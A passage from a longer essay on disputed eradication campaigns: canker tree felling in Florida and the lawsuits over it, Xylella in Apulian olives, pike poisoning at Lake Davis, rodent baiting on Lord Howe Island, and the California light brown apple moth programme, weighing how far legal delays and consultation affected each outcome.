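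A 125-foot radius around an infected tree caught only 30 to 41 percent of new infections, according to the Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal's *Florida Dept. of Agriculture and Consumer Services v. Haire* (2003). About twenty scientists, regulators and growers agreed on a new radius of 1,900 feet (579 metres), which would catch 95 percent. This was a compromise, because they knew that some bacteria had travelled up to 18 kilometres. Even so, each infected tree now required felling every citrus tree on roughly a square kilometre, about 230 times the area covered by the old radius.

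The new radius also depended on finding and felling infected trees quickly. The group chose it to cover the spread from an infected tree within 30 days, but symptoms were easiest to see 107 days after a storm. If inspectors or crews were late, the bacteria could already have spread beyond the circle. To find outbreaks sooner, the programme selected up to 144 garden trees in each square mile of some districts and inspected them every 30 days.

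### Two rounds of injunctions

Crews began applying the 1,900-foot rule in March 2000. It covered about 2,050 square kilometres of greater Miami and an estimated 700,000 garden trees. The Christian Science Monitor's *In Florida, a bitter fight over cutting down orange trees* describes workers with chainsaws arriving in people's yards, often unannounced. When owners tried to stop the crews, police arrested one and pepper-sprayed others.

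In November 2000 a judge granted an injunction that let the crews fell only trees with visible symptoms. One ground was that the state's agriculture department had not adopted the rule as administrative law required. An appeal court reversed the order in 2001 because the owners should have gone to an administrative hearing first, but most felling stayed on hold while they did so.

Gottwald and his two co-authors write that only 60,000 to 80,000 of the 700,000 trees were left when the injunction came, which would mean the crews had finished about 90 percent of the work in eight months. Other counts make this doubtful. WFSU's *Brian P. Patchen v. Florida Dept. of Agriculture* (2003) gives about 380,000 residential trees destroyed statewide under the policy by January 2003, more than two years after the injunction. Gottwald and his co-authors count nearly 600,000 garden trees by March 2002,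 but that includes trees that crews had only cut back. All three worked for the agencies in the programme or on its research, and they blame the courts for delaying it.

The legislature then wrote the 1,900-foot radius into law, and the governor signed it on 18 March 2002, about 16 months after the injunction. Homeowners, several cities and two counties also challenged the law. After a ten-day hearing, Judge Fleet in Broward County, which includes Fort Lauderdale, declared it unconstitutional and barred the department from entering private property anywhere in Florida without a valid search warrant.

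The department had already inspected 2,350 properties in one part of the county and found 50 infected trees. It now applied for warrants to search 7,402 properties there. Another judge approved them on condition that crews felled only infected trees, but Fleet barred the department from using them. The department then applied for warrants for just 69 properties where a laboratory had confirmed canker. Fleet refused again, partly because a single application covered all of them. For a time, court orders protected infected trees as well as trees that might be infected.

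The appeal court reversed most of these orders in January 2003. The Supreme Court of Florida settled the matter in February 2004, when it upheld the law in *Haire v. Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services*.

### What the owners argued and how the courts answered

A strong precedent supported the owners' property claim. In 1957 Florida's Supreme Court had stopped the state from felling healthy citrus trees around trees infested with a root-eating worm. The court held that the state could destroy property without compensation only when danger was imminent and "within the narrowest limits of actual necessity". The comparison with canker was weakened by the speed of spread, since the worm moved about 36 feet a year, which gave growers time to argue their case, while canker could cross several miles in one storm.

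The courts relied mainly on another difference, the canker law's provision for compensation. If the state pays, the law need only be reasonably related to its purpose. The appeal court also cited a 1928 US Supreme Court ruling that let Virginia fell ornamental cedars near apple orchards because the cedars harboured a disease that harmed only the apples. Like the cedar owners, a Miami household with one orange tree lost property to protect somebody else's business. The ruling shows that a state may make that choice, but not that the household should bear the cost.

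The owners called experts in econometrics and geostatistics, who criticised how Gottwald had collected and analysed his data. Fleet found the study unsound. The appeal judges replied that neither expert was trained to apply these methods to plant disease or had proposed another distance. But their main reason was that a legislature may act on debatable science without first defending it at trial. The Supreme Court of Florida agreed, so neither court had to decide whether 1,900 feet was the right distance.

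An individual owner had even less room to argue about proof. After receiving notice, the owner had ten days to ask the appeal court for a stay, which suspends an order during an appeal. The owner could dispute only whether the tree stood within 1,900 feet of an infected one, so evidence that it looked healthy was irrelevant. This was harsh, but it follows from the biology, because a newly infected tree looks healthy too.

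The owners won their challenge to the searches. The Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal struck down a provision of the 2002 law that let a single warrant cover an entire county, because the US Constitution requires a warrant to describe the particular place to be searched. The department had argued that it needed no warrant because canker was an emergency. The judges disagreed, noting that crews had often left infected trees standing for "days, weeks or months", which was enough time to get a warrant.

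The same ruling made warrants much easier to get by letting one application list many properties and letting judges sign electronically. Warrants still caused some delay. The Florida Joint Administrative Procedures Committee notes that they lapsed after ten days, so staff sometimes had to go back several times before they could enter a property.

### What a garden tree was worth

The state offered homeowners $100 a tree, which it cut to $55 for the 2003–04 budget year, and it paid only if the legislature had set aside the money. Some owners got a shop gift card instead of payment for their first tree. Lawyers for the state argued that it owed nothing more, because a tree exposed to canker had no value. Two lower courts accepted this argument in the case of the Patchens, a couple who had lost six large fruit trees.

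The argument makes sense for a nursery, which can't sell exposed stock. The appeal judges in the Broward case pointed out that it makes much less sense for a family that eats the fruit. The owners failed to save their trees, but in 2004 the Supreme Court of Florida held that the fixed payments were only a minimum and that owners of healthy trees could ask a court for their full value.

Collecting the money took years. In May 2010 an appeal court upheld an award to the owners of more than 100,000 healthy trees in Broward. Burling (2010), in *Government's noxious nuisance defense defeated after citrus trees destroyed*, puts the award at over $11.5 million before deductions, or a little over $100 a tree. The judgment after deductions was $8,043,542, according to the Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal. If the deductions were for earlier payments, the owners had received less than a third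 of their trees' value before the judgment.

Paying owners in full from the start would have cost little compared with the programme as a whole. At the Broward rate, the nearly 600,000 garden trees that crews had felled or cut back by March 2002 would have cost about $65 million, while the programme spent nearly $1 billion. Some owners wanted to keep their trees and would have sued anyway, but prompt payment would have removed one of their best legal arguments, since the courts upheld the law largely because it promised compensation.

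### The hurricanes

Three hurricanes and a tropical storm crossed Florida in 2004 and carried canker up to 56 kilometres from known infections. In response, crews felled an estimated 25,779 hectares of commercial citrus in 2005, but they hadn't finished when Hurricane Wilma struck on 24 October. A month later, a canker expert at the state's agriculture department told the *Miami Herald* that "we will not win" if such weather continued (Long, 2005, *Canker worries spread*).

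The agencies could not wait a year for symptoms to show where Wilma had taken the bacteria, so they asked for a forecast. Gottwald and Irey (2007), in *Post-hurricane Analysis of Citrus Canker II*, built it from hourly wind and rain. They assumed that bacteria travel more than a few metres only when strong wind and rain coincide, and gave each hour a score:

I = (w / 33.5) × (r / 5.08)

Here w is the wind speed in metres per second and r is the rainfall in centimetres per hour. An hour counted only if the wind reached 8 metres per second and the rain 0.318 centimetres. From the 2004 storms they worked out how far canker had travelled for a given total score. They then applied this to every infection known when Wilma passed, in each direction the wind had blown.

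The team predicted that the 1,900-foot rule would require felling another 68,676 hectares, about a quarter of the commercial citrus left in Florida. A second, simpler method gave a similar figure and let the team compare different distances.

| Felling radius (feet) | Commercial citrus to fell (hectares) | Share of Florida's total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15,578 | 6% |
| 500 | 28,135 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 41,250 | 16% |
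| 1,900 | 64,262 | 25% |
| 3,600 | 99,319 | 38% |

These figures are rough. Gottwald and Irey scaled them up from one citrus district, and the agencies allowed for an error of 25 percent. Still, none of the choices was attractive. A short radius would have spared most groves at first but missed many infections, so crews would have had to keep coming back.

The growers, who had pressed for the 1,900-foot law, decided their industry could not survive such losses. Researchers at an international workshop that November also concluded that canker had spread too widely to eradicate. On 11 January 2006 the US Department of Agriculture gave up on eradication, and on 3 May Florida's House of Representatives voted unanimously to repeal the felling law. Homeowners had fought the rule for more than five years without getting rid of it, but it fell within months once it threatened a quarter of the commercial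 groves.

### Courts or hurricanes

When the first injunction came in November 2000, eradication was plausible but far from certain. The 1,900-foot method worked in at least one place, a residential area of Hillsborough County that then stayed free of canker for two years. But the disease had already reached commercial groves in several counties, and people had brought at least three separate strains into Florida within about two decades. The second part of the delay test is easier, because the crews had money and legal backing and were felling trees when the judge stopped them.

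It is harder to judge whether canker outgrew the programme during the halt. The infected area had reached 1,701 square kilometres by March 2002, but it is unclear how much of that growth came after the injunction. Canker also spreads in bursts when storms come, rather than growing fairly steadily each year as the squirrels in Piedmont did. Delay is dangerous mostly because it makes a bad storm more likely to arrive before the crews have finished.

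Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 20 percent chance of a storm bad enough to ruin the programme. The chance of at least one such storm in t years is then 1 − 0.8ᵗ, which is about 26 percent over a 16-month halt and 87 percent over a nine-year campaign.

The storms that did the worst damage came more than two years after the first injunction ended, so the halt ruined Florida's chance of eradicating canker only if crews would otherwise have finished clearing Miami before the 2004 hurricane season. If they really had just 60,000 to 80,000 trees left in November 2000, they probably would have finished, and the hurricanes would have spread canker from far fewer infected trees. If the lower count is closer to the truth, they might well still have been working when the hurricanes came.

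The programme had also lost more time before any judge stopped it, taking four and a half years to adopt a radius that could work. That included the year in which the state itself suspended the felling of exposed trees. The backlog that remained when Hurricane Wilma struck can't be blamed on the courts either, because the Supreme Court had upheld the law 20 months earlier. Gottwald and Irey attribute that backlog to the size and logistics of the job. The hurricanes ended the chance of eradication. The injunctions probably made failure more likely, but the ineffective 125-foot radius did at least as much harm.

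### Olive trees in Apulia

In October 2013 scientists announced that *Xylella fastidiosa* had reached Europe, in the olive groves of Apulia, Italy's biggest producer of olive oil. Insects carry the bacterium from plant to plant, and there is no cure for an infected tree. Two years later, Putinja reported in *Italian Court Orders Halt to Destruction of Olive Trees in Puglia* that more than 74,000 acres (about 30,000 hectares) of groves in the region's southern tip had been devastated.

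The European Commission can set plant health rules for the whole European Union. In 2015 it ordered Italy to remove every plant that could host the bacterium within 100 metres of an infected one, even if the plant had no symptoms. It based the distance on how far the insects that spread the bacterium travel. They can cover almost 100 metres in 12 days, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2019).

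Scientific American's *Mistrust of Scientists Is Allowing the Xylella Bacterium to Kill Italy's Olive* describes how the rule looked to farmers. Someone sprayed a red X on the trunk, and forestry agents later arrived unannounced with chainsaws. Farmers who had worked the groves all their lives insisted that many of the marked trees were healthy. Protesters disputed that the bacterium was causing the dieback at all. In October 2015, 21 growers who wanted proof that their trees were infected persuaded a regional court to suspend the felling for three weeks while scientists ran more tests.

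A longer halt began on 18 December 2015, when public prosecutors in Lecce, the province where the outbreak began, seized the trees due for felling and placed ten people under investigation. As in the squirrel case, researchers who had advised on an eradication faced criminal charges or the threat of them. The ten included Giuseppe Silletti, the special commissioner in charge of the emergency. Scientific American's *Italian Scientists under Investigation after Olive-Tree Deaths* counts nine scientists and one official, while the magazine's later *Gridlock over Italy's Olive Tree Deaths Starts to Ease* counts five of each. *Prosecutor in Lecce Seizes Olive Trees, Investigates Scientists for 'Misrepresentation'* (Granitto, 2015) reports that the suspected offences included spreading a plant disease, so the prosecutors in effect suspected some of the people fighting the outbreak of having helped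 to cause it.

The prosecutors released the trees on 28 July 2016, after seven months. ANSA's *Puglia olive trees released in Xylella probe* (2016) put the number at 2,223. They said that the state of emergency was over and the trees were no longer at risk, but this did not mean they accepted that Silletti had been right to mark them. The case against the ten ended in 2019 without a trial. The Lecce prosecutors passed their findings to colleagues in Bari, who were to examine how officials had spent the money for fighting the disease, Courthouse News reported.

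### The European rulings

Growers had also challenged the 100-metre rule in an Italian administrative court, which asked the EU's highest court whether the rule was valid. On 9 June 2016, while the seized trees were still standing, the EU court ruled that the Commission could require the removal of plants near an infected one even if they had no symptoms (Court of Justice of the European Union, *La Commission peut obliger les États membres à enlever tous les végétaux*, 2016).

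The judges accepted that some of the science was uncertain but relied on the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a serious risk before they have full proof. Agence Europe's *Court validates Commission measures for tackling Xylella fastidiosa* reports that they called the felling "strictly proportionate" to its aim, because the insects fly about 100 metres and newly infected plants may look healthy. The court also held that owners could still have a right to compensation, even though the EU rules did not mention one.

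The growers' demand for proof therefore got much the same answer as in Florida. Their sense of loss was perhaps easier to sympathize with, because a family can replant a garden orange tree and eat from it within a few years, while an olive grove may have been in a family for generations, and a standard payment per tree does little to make up for that. Francesco Salamini, a plant geneticist leading an independent report on the affair for Italy's national academy, called the public resistance "understandable".

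By 2016 the Commission had accepted that the bacterium was established in parts of Apulia, and it allowed Italy to contain the bacterium there rather than eradicate it. Italy still had to remove infected plants immediately in a 20-kilometre-wide strip along the edge of the infected zone. The Commission sued Italy for failing to do this, and in September 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union found that Italy had broken its obligations.

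The Commission later halved the felling radius to 50 metres and limited the felling of healthy plants to those of the same species as the infected ones, according to the trade publication Hortipoint. The Commission cited new research and experience from earlier outbreaks. The change gives some support to growers who thought the first rule excessive, although they could not have shown that in 2015. In Florida, better measurements had led to a larger felling radius.

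### Whether eradication was possible when scientists found the bacterium

Italy had lost its chance of eradicating *Xylella* from Apulia before the prosecutors acted. Abbott's *Scientists blamed for olive-tree ruin* described the bacterium as endemic in Lecce province in 2015, which made complete eradication impossible. By then the regional government was planning to use the area as an open-air laboratory. The prosecutors' seizure came about seven months after that plan was announced, so the case fails the first question of the delay test.

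It is less certain that eradication was already impossible in October 2013. The insects' range gives a rough estimate of how far the infection had spread by then. If they carried the bacterium 100 metres every 12 days, all year round, it would advance about three kilometres a year from a single starting point. The groves devastated by 2015 would fill a circle with a radius of almost ten kilometres, and the bacterium would have needed more than three years to spread that far. On those assumptions, the infection already covered at least 40 square kilometres when scientists identified it.

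The true area was probably much larger, because olive trees take time to wither and the 2015 count would have missed trees that were infected but still green. But people can also move infected plants over long distances, so the bacterium could have started later and spread faster than the estimate assumes. Florida failed to eradicate canker from a similar area, with far more money and a law that let its crews fell healthy trees. Italy had no 100-metre rule until more than a year after the discovery. Even at the start, Italy very probably could not have eradicated the bacterium with the measures it was ready to take.

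The halt may have done more damage farther north, where crews were trying to keep the bacterium out of healthy groves. Insects could spread it from each infected tree left standing near the edge of the zone. It is hard to establish how far it spread there in those seven months, partly because local authorities, unsure of their legal position, had also blocked monitoring of the disease.

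## Disputes over poison: pike in Lake Davis and rodents on Lord Howe Island

The owners in Florida and Apulia were defending their own trees, but poison worries more people because it can get into water and food that a whole community shares. To remove northern pike, a predatory fish, the state of California poisoned Lake Davis, which supplied a town with drinking water. On Lord Howe Island, in Australia, workers put rodent bait in and around people's homes. Both projects took more than a decade, and both needed a second attempt.

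### What the poisons do

Rotenone, a poison from the roots of certain tropical plants, stops cells from using oxygen. It enters a fish quickly through the gills, and the fish suffocates even in water with plenty of oxygen. People and other mammals absorb much less of it when they swallow it. But rotenone also kills native fish and many water insects. The commercial liquids contain other chemicals that dissolve the rotenone or make it more potent, and some of these stay in the water longer than the rotenone.

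Brodifacoum, a rodent bait, works more slowly. It stops the body from recycling vitamin K, which blood needs to clot, and the animal dies of internal bleeding some days later. The delay makes the bait more effective, because a rat that felt ill at once would stop eating before it swallowed a lethal dose. The main danger is to birds, which can die from eating either the bait or a poisoned rat.

Managers turn to poison because other methods leave too many animals behind. According to *California Officials Tackle a Toothy Lake Predator*, the state also tried angling, electric shocks and explosives at Lake Davis, but none of them got rid of the pike. On Lord Howe, some mice have such small territories that bait stations have to be ten metres apart. Covering the whole island would take about 145,000 stations, many of them on the cliffs of two mountains some 800 metres high. A helicopter can scatter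 loose bait there instead.

Delay affects poisoning differently from trapping. Trappers remove a limited number of animals a year, while a poison kills a share of however many there are. If each animal has a small chance s of surviving, independently of the others, the chance that none of N animals survives is

P = (1 − s)ᴺ

If each animal has a hypothetical one in 10,000 chance of surviving, P, the chance that none survive, is about 90 percent for 1,000 animals and 37 percent for 10,000, so a growing population still makes failure more likely. But the survivors are often animals in a place the poison missed, in which case the number of animals elsewhere hardly matters.

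### A town's drinking water

Nobody knew of any pike in California until 1989, when the state's Department of Fish and Game confirmed them in Frenchman's Reservoir, in the Sierra Nevada. Lee's *Northern Pike Control at Lake Davis, California* reports that the department treated the reservoir and its tributaries two years later with Nusyn-Noxfish, a rotenone product, and considered the treatment a success. In 1994 an angler caught a pike in Lake Davis, 15 miles to the west, where someone had probably released the fish illegally.

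The department planned to repeat what had worked at Frenchman's Reservoir. But Lake Davis supplied drinking water to Portola, a town of about 2,200 people, and many residents didn't want poison in it. Lawsuits and a long environmental review followed, and some department employees received threats. The California Department of Fish and Game's official notice, *Lake Davis Northern Pike Eradication Project* (1997), declared that the treatment would have no significant impact on the environment.

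Opponents went to court again at the last minute, and some resorted to civil disobedience in the hours before the treatment on 15 October 1997, but the department went ahead. High Country News' *Plumas lake poisoned despite civil disobedience* says 33,000 gallons of chemicals were used, while UC Davis' *New Angle Needed to Get Pike Out of Lake Davis* gives 76,000. Within a week, workers had collected 15 tons of dead fish. High Country News puts the cost of the project at $2 million. Residues remained in the lake for months, and the state later paid the community a settlement.

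In May 1999 pike turned up in the lake again. UC Davis cites DNA evidence that they were probably survivors of the first treatment rather than new fish someone had released. The objectors had been right to worry about the water, and the people of Portola had put up with the poison but still had pike in the lake.

The dispute probably didn't cause this failure. The lawsuits and the review delayed the treatment, and the pike presumably multiplied in the meantime, which would have lowered the odds of killing them all. But if a few fish survived in an inlet the rotenone didn't reach, they could have survived a treatment in 1995 too.

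### If the pike had passed the dam

Water from Lake Davis flows through Grizzly Valley Dam and eventually reaches the Sacramento River and its delta. The state mainly feared that pike would spread downstream and feed on California's salmon, which support a valuable fishery, and on rarer fish such as the Sacramento splittail. The pike could have gone over the dam, or an angler could have carried a few past it in a bucket.

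Once pike were breeding in the delta, eradicating them would have been practically impossible. A reservoir holds still water, and its managers can close the outlet until the poison breaks down. The California Department of Fish and Game's *Lake Davis Pike Eradication Project* (2007) records that the department kept the dam's outflow shut during the second treatment for longer than the 45 days it had first planned. Nobody can stop the flow through a river delta, so the water would dilute the rotenone and carry it away. A dose strong enough to kill every pike would also kill the salmon that the state was trying to protect.

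The risk of pike escaping therefore accumulated each year, as the risk of a hurricane did in Florida. If the yearly chance of escape were 5 percent, for example, the chance of at least one escape in the eight years between the pike's return and the second treatment would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 percent. Nobody knows the true figure, but the state was partly lucky that the fish were still confined to the lake when it was ready to try again.

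### The second treatment

After 1999 the department tried to control and contain the pike while it worked with a local steering committee on what to do next. In January 2007 it announced a new treatment and described the period as nearly eight years of partnership (California Department of Fish and Game's *DFG Announces Project to Eradicate Northern Pike from Lake Davis* (2007)). The plan still relied on rotenone, but in a new liquid formulation called CFT Legumine. The state carried out an environmental review jointly with the US Forest Service, which owns the land.

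By then some residents openly supported the state. They built a 13-foot papier-mâché pike with nails for teeth and burned it in support of the eradication. The failure of the other methods may have done as much to persuade people as the meetings did, because after eight years of angling, electricity and explosives, it was hard to accuse the state of ignoring the alternatives.

The treatment began on 10 September 2007 and covered all of the lake's tributary streams. Nevada Appeal's *Davis Lake poison treatment yields 75 percent catfish* reports that workers collected about 41,000 pounds of dead fish. In December the state began restocking the lake with 33,000 pounds of trout, but the lake stayed closed to anglers because one last residue from the treatment was still in the water (Parkway Blog, *Lake Davis update*, 2007). The state later reopened it. Capitol Weekly's *Fish and Game gives go-ahead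 to fish in Lake Davis* notes that locals had long been sceptical of the state's efforts.

This time the eradication seems to have worked. According to the California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Northern Pike and Lake Davis*, the state now regularly stocks the lake with rainbow trout, which it would have little reason to do if pike were still there to eat them.

### Eighteen years on Lord Howe Island

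Lord Howe is a volcanic island of 1,455 hectares, about 600 kilometres off the Australian coast, with about 445 permanent residents. Mice arrived around the 1860s. Black rats came ashore in 1918, when a ship ran aground, and reached plague numbers within two years. The rats probably helped to wipe out five bird, 13 invertebrate and two plant species that lived nowhere else. For most of a century the islanders fought the rats with dogs, guns, poison and a bounty on tails.

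*Lord Howe Island Rodent Eradication Project* (Nixon and Harper, 2025) is the fullest account of the eradication. It is the final report of the Lord Howe Island Board, the state body that runs the island. Nixon works for the board, and Harper managed the baiting on the ground and wrote up the later search for surviving rodents. Neither is an outsider, but they are frank about mistakes.

In 1999 a review for the board advised against eradication, partly because people lived there and much of the island was hard to reach. Two years later a feasibility study concluded that it could be done. By then New Zealand teams had cleared larger islands using helicopters with satellite navigation, together with newer poisons such as brodifacoum. These improved methods made eradication feasible on Lord Howe some 80 years after rats had filled the island.

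The board published a draft plan in 2009 and invited comments. In 2012 it secured about A$9 million from the federal and state governments. But opposition was so strong that the board suspended the plan in early 2014 and hired consultants to talk to residents. In May 2015 it asked everyone on the island's electoral roll to choose between expanding existing rodent control and moving on to planning an eradication and seeking approval for it. The table shows this vote alongside other measures of opinion.

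| Year | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 83 written submissions on the draft plan | 37 in favour, of which 15 came from the island; 39 against, all from islanders or people closely linked to them |
| 2015 | 204 residents | 52% for planning an eradication, 48% for expanded control |
| 2016 | 128 submissions to the environmental review, from islanders and mainlanders | 118 in favour, 10 against |
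| 2024 | Voluntary survey of the community | 78% in favour of eradicating rodents |

The 2015 majority was about eight people. Because 71 percent of the roll had responded, the result fairly represented a divided island. The board treated it as permission to seek approvals. It also agreed to a second study of the health risks, because some residents thought the first, which the board had commissioned, wasn't independent. The state's chief scientist ran the new study, and two members of a community working group helped set its scope.

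The board made its final decision in September 2017 and aimed to bait in the winter of 2018. Its staff began serious work on the permit applications only after that decision, and the project needed more than 20 approvals. The federal pesticides regulator was moving to another city and had lost many of its scientists. It approved the bait, but a tribunal challenge led to the permit's withdrawal, and the board had to apply again.

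Besides the missing permit, many residents still hadn't agreed to let workers onto their land when the new ground operations manager visited in January 2018, and a board election had put further decisions on hold. By the time the new board met in March, it was too late to order the bait and hire the staff for that winter. Because the work had to start in winter, the delay of a few months postponed it by a year.

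Opponents therefore caused less of the delay than one might expect. Of the 18 years between the feasibility study and the baiting, 11 passed before the project had funding. The suspension for consultation lasted about 16 months. The tribunal case added some further delay, but the project would probably have missed the 2018 season even without the case.

### Baiting an inhabited island

Residents feared for their children, their pets, the island's birds and the tourist trade. The first health study calculated that a small child would have to eat about 200 pellets at once to die. Nixon and Harper accept that such a calculation doesn't make parents comfortable with poison lying in a garden 600 kilometres from the mainland. Many residents refused to have loose bait on their land.

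The operations manager also worried that a mixture of loose bait and bait stations would leave gaps. The team therefore used stations throughout the settled area. This required about 19,000 stations outdoors, instead of the 5,000 proposed in 2001, and another 4,300 inside buildings. This part of the work cost 7.5 times the original estimate. The whole project had a budget of A$9.5 million in 2012 and cost more than A$15 million.

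Every household had to let the workers in, because a single untreated house could shelter enough rats to restart the population. By September 2018, 121 of the 125 leaseholders had agreed to an access plan. The board spent two years arranging a legal order to let it enter without consent, but never used it because the last few leaseholders came to an agreement. Bertolino and his colleagues recommended a similar approach after their trouble with Italian landowners, with legal power available but kept for hard cases.

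Some residents would admit only certain workers at certain times, so a planning team telephoned each household before each visit, which took place every 8 to 12 days. It helped that the project had hired 63 islanders, more than a fifth of the working-age population, including a few whom almost any household would let in.

Between May and November 2019 the teams baited the settlement, while two helicopters dropped 47 tonnes of bait over the rest of the island. Nobody reported a person or pet eating the bait or showing signs of poisoning.

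### The rats that survived

On 14 April 2021, about 18 months after the last sign of a rat, a resident reported seeing one. Within a day, staff had found and killed a pregnant female and a young male. Managers and outside experts assumed that new rats had arrived by ship or plane, while biosecurity staff on the island thought some had survived the baiting. Genetic tests later showed that the biosecurity staff were right, and that the new population may have descended from just two rats.

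The survivors were hard to catch because they had plenty of natural food and seemed wary of the devices. The team checked wax tags, which record the tooth marks of rats that chew them, 39,583 times and found five marks. Dogs and cameras worked much better. The rats mostly ignored the poison until the team added avocado. By 2 August the team had accounted for 96 rats, and it found no more in another three months of searching.

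Speed mattered much more in 2021 than it had in the previous 18 years, because the survivors had room to multiply, whereas before 2019 the rodents had already filled the island and could not increase much. In one model, two rats would have become 2,800 in the 18 months before the sighting, doubling every seven or eight weeks. The real population grew more slowly at first, perhaps because the two animals took a year to find each other or because the poison had harmed their fertility. If it had then grown at the modelled rate, 100 rats would have become more than 1,000 during another six months of delay. The board had obtained an emergency permit for rodent poison in August 2019, so it did not have to start the approval process from the beginning.

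The residents' conditions may have contributed to the rats' survival. All the surviving rats lived in the northern part of the settlement, where the teams had relied on bait stations, and Nixon and Harper conclude that a small percentage of rats avoid these. Loose bait might have killed them. But a team that insisted on it might not have got into some gardens, and rats there would have had no bait at all.

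In July 2023 teams searched the island with dogs, cameras and other devices and found no rodents. ACAP's *Australia's Lord Howe Island is declared free of introduced rats and mice* (2023) reported the result that October. As of November 2025, the board knew of no new arrivals. It spends about A$2 million a year keeping out rodents and other invasive species, a cost the early studies largely left out.

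### What the poison did to other wildlife

Trials with harmless bait had shown that two native birds were especially at risk, the flightless woodhen and a crow-like bird called the currawong. Before the baiting, keepers from a Sydney zoo moved about 220 woodhens (roughly 90 percent of them) and 129 currawongs (roughly half) into pens. Three of the woodhens died in captivity, one of them after eating bait in the wild, and vets put down four sick currawongs. Nixon and Harper say more birds would normally have died outside over the same period. The number of carcasses of other native species stayed below regulators' limits.

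Objectors who had worried about contamination of the sea were partly right. After the first helicopter drop, two of 20 samples of fish flesh contained traces of brodifacoum, at levels well below the health limit. Some fish livers also contained traces, and until June 2024 the authorities advised people not to eat the livers of fish caught near the shore. Some islanders had used brodifacoum at home for years, and the project had taken too few samples before the drop to show how much of the contamination came from its own bait.

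The wildlife has recovered strongly. Woodhen numbers have risen by more than 400 percent. Black-winged petrels now raise chicks in over half of their breeding attempts, up from 5 percent. Researchers found a tiny snail that nobody had recorded for over a century. The University of Sydney's *Rodent eradication sparks insect boom on Lord Howe Island* (May 2026) reported a rebound among invertebrates, including a native cockroach. But some birds show no measurable benefit so far, and several weeds are spreading faster now that no rodents eat them.

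The delay postponed the recovery of the island's wildlife by 18 years, and any species that had died out in that time would not have come back. But the rats and mice were confined to the island, so the board could still attempt in 2019 the eradication it might have carried out a decade earlier. At Lake Davis, a single wet winter or careless angler could have spread the pike beyond the lake and permanently ended the chance to eradicate them.

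### Whether consultation helped

At Lake Davis, consultation may have secured permission for the second treatment without making it more effective, since the rotenone would have killed the same fish with or without residents' support. The state had poisoned the lake over their objections in 1997, but doing so again would have been much harder after the residues and the settlement. The years of meetings gave the pike more time to escape. A shorter consultation might have achieved as much, although residents may have needed to see the other methods fail first.

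On Lord Howe the work couldn't succeed without the residents' cooperation, because the teams had to enter their homes every week or two. But most of the early consultation did little good. The board at first aimed to inform people about its plan rather than involve them in it, and its message kept changing. One team member reportedly assured residents that the project could not go ahead without 100 percent support, which was untrue and caused great frustration later. In a 2024 survey, 56 percent of respondents felt they had had little or no influence over the technical decisions.

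The project won most of its cooperation in the last two or three years, through individual talks with leaseholders and local hiring. The vote gave the board some legitimacy, but it didn't persuade anyone to let the teams in. The goodwill helped again in 2021, when a resident spotted the first rat and people let the teams back in. Consultation therefore seems to deserve part of the credit for the success, but it may not have needed to take so long.

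Managers can do without this kind of consent where nobody lives. In 2001 the US National Park Service began using the poison brodifacoum against rats on Anacapa Island, off southern California. Two animal rights activists landed and spread an antidote, and a ranger arrested them. *Obstacles to removing non-native species from a national park* (Dilsaver, 2023) reports that their allies' lawsuit failed and that the island was free of rats by the end of 2002. Within two years, the hatching success of the Scripps's murrelet, a seabird that nests there, had risen by 96 percent.

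### The Farallon Islands

A similar plan for the South Farallon Islands, 27 miles off San Francisco, has stalled. The US Fish and Wildlife Service first proposed killing the house mice there in 2011, according to *Stop the Farallon Islands Poison Drop*, a page by WildCare, which opposes the plan. The environmental impact statement alone cost about $1,185,000 (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, *South Farallon Islands Invasive House Mouse Eradication Project*). In July 2019 the agency withdrew its request for state approval when several members of the California Coastal Commission seemed ready to vote against it (Los Angeles Times, *Plan to dump rat poison on Farallon Islands questioned by California Coastal*, 2019).

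The agency later won conditional approval, in July 2022 according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, but then the money ran short. Federal cuts in 2025 ended year-round conservation work on the islands, according to SFist's *Federal cuts end year round conservation on the Farallon Islands* (2025). Million Trees' *A Reprieve for Wildlife on the Farallon Islands*, on a blog that has long opposed the plan, reports that the government has shelved the bait drop for lack of funds. The blog's main objection is to the likely deaths of other animals, including a predicted 1,100 western gulls. In 2026, Million Trees' *Eradication* reported no public record of progress on the project.

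## The light brown apple moth in California: were the objectors right?

When California set out to eradicate the light brown apple moth in 2007, residents feared the spray, and several entomologists argued that the moth was a minor pest and that the state couldn't get rid of it. The objectors at Lake Davis and on Lord Howe also mostly feared the poison, but they didn't deny that pike and rats do harm. Courts halted the moth spraying in 2008, the authorities gave up on eradication in 2010, and the damage they had forecast never appeared.

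### From a Berkeley garden to an emergency law

The moth is native to Australia. Its caterpillars roll leaves into shelters, feed on hundreds of kinds of plants and sometimes spoil fruit. The moth had reached New Zealand, Hawaii and England when a retired entomologist identified one in his garden in Berkeley in early 2007. APHIS, the plant health agency of the US Department of Agriculture, confirmed the find in March and in May restricted the movement of nursery plants and crops out of infested counties.

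APHIS also asked ten scientists for advice. According to the California Court of Appeal's *North Coast Rivers Alliance v. Kawamura*, nobody had ever eradicated the moth from a country, but the group thought California could do it because the population there was still fairly small. The group wanted to rely mainly on a synthetic pheromone, sprayed from aircraft where necessary. *Failure by design* (Carey, Harder and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting plan to spray about 450,000 acres once a month, nine months a year, for five to seven years. The regions to be sprayed, which included the San Francisco Bay Area, had 8 to 10 million residents.

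An emergency declaration let the California Department of Food and Agriculture (CDFA) start before finishing an environmental review. In September 2007 state legislators passed an urgency law that called the moth a "clear, present, significant, and imminent danger". They put the potential damage to apples, pears, oranges and grapes at $133 million or more, and CDFA warned that a statewide infestation could cost billions of dollars a year. The federal Environmental Protection Agency waived its public comment period on the pheromone because time was short.

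There is a good argument for exemptions like this. CDFA's eventual review took two years, in which the moth could produce four to six generations on California's northern coast. But an agency that is exempt from finishing a review before it acts can still start one, and CDFA didn't begin its review until February 2008, a year after the moth was discovered.

### How the pheromone disrupts mating

A female moth gives off a scent, or pheromone, that males follow to find her. The spray, called Checkmate, releases a synthetic version from tiny capsules for 30 to 90 days. With the scent everywhere, most males can't find a female. The spray doesn't kill the moths, but few of them reproduce.

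Suppose the moth population normally multiplies by R each generation. If only a share m of the females that would have mated still do so, the population multiplies by Rm, so it shrinks only if m is below 1/R. If R were 5, the spray would have to prevent more than 80 percent of matings in each generation.

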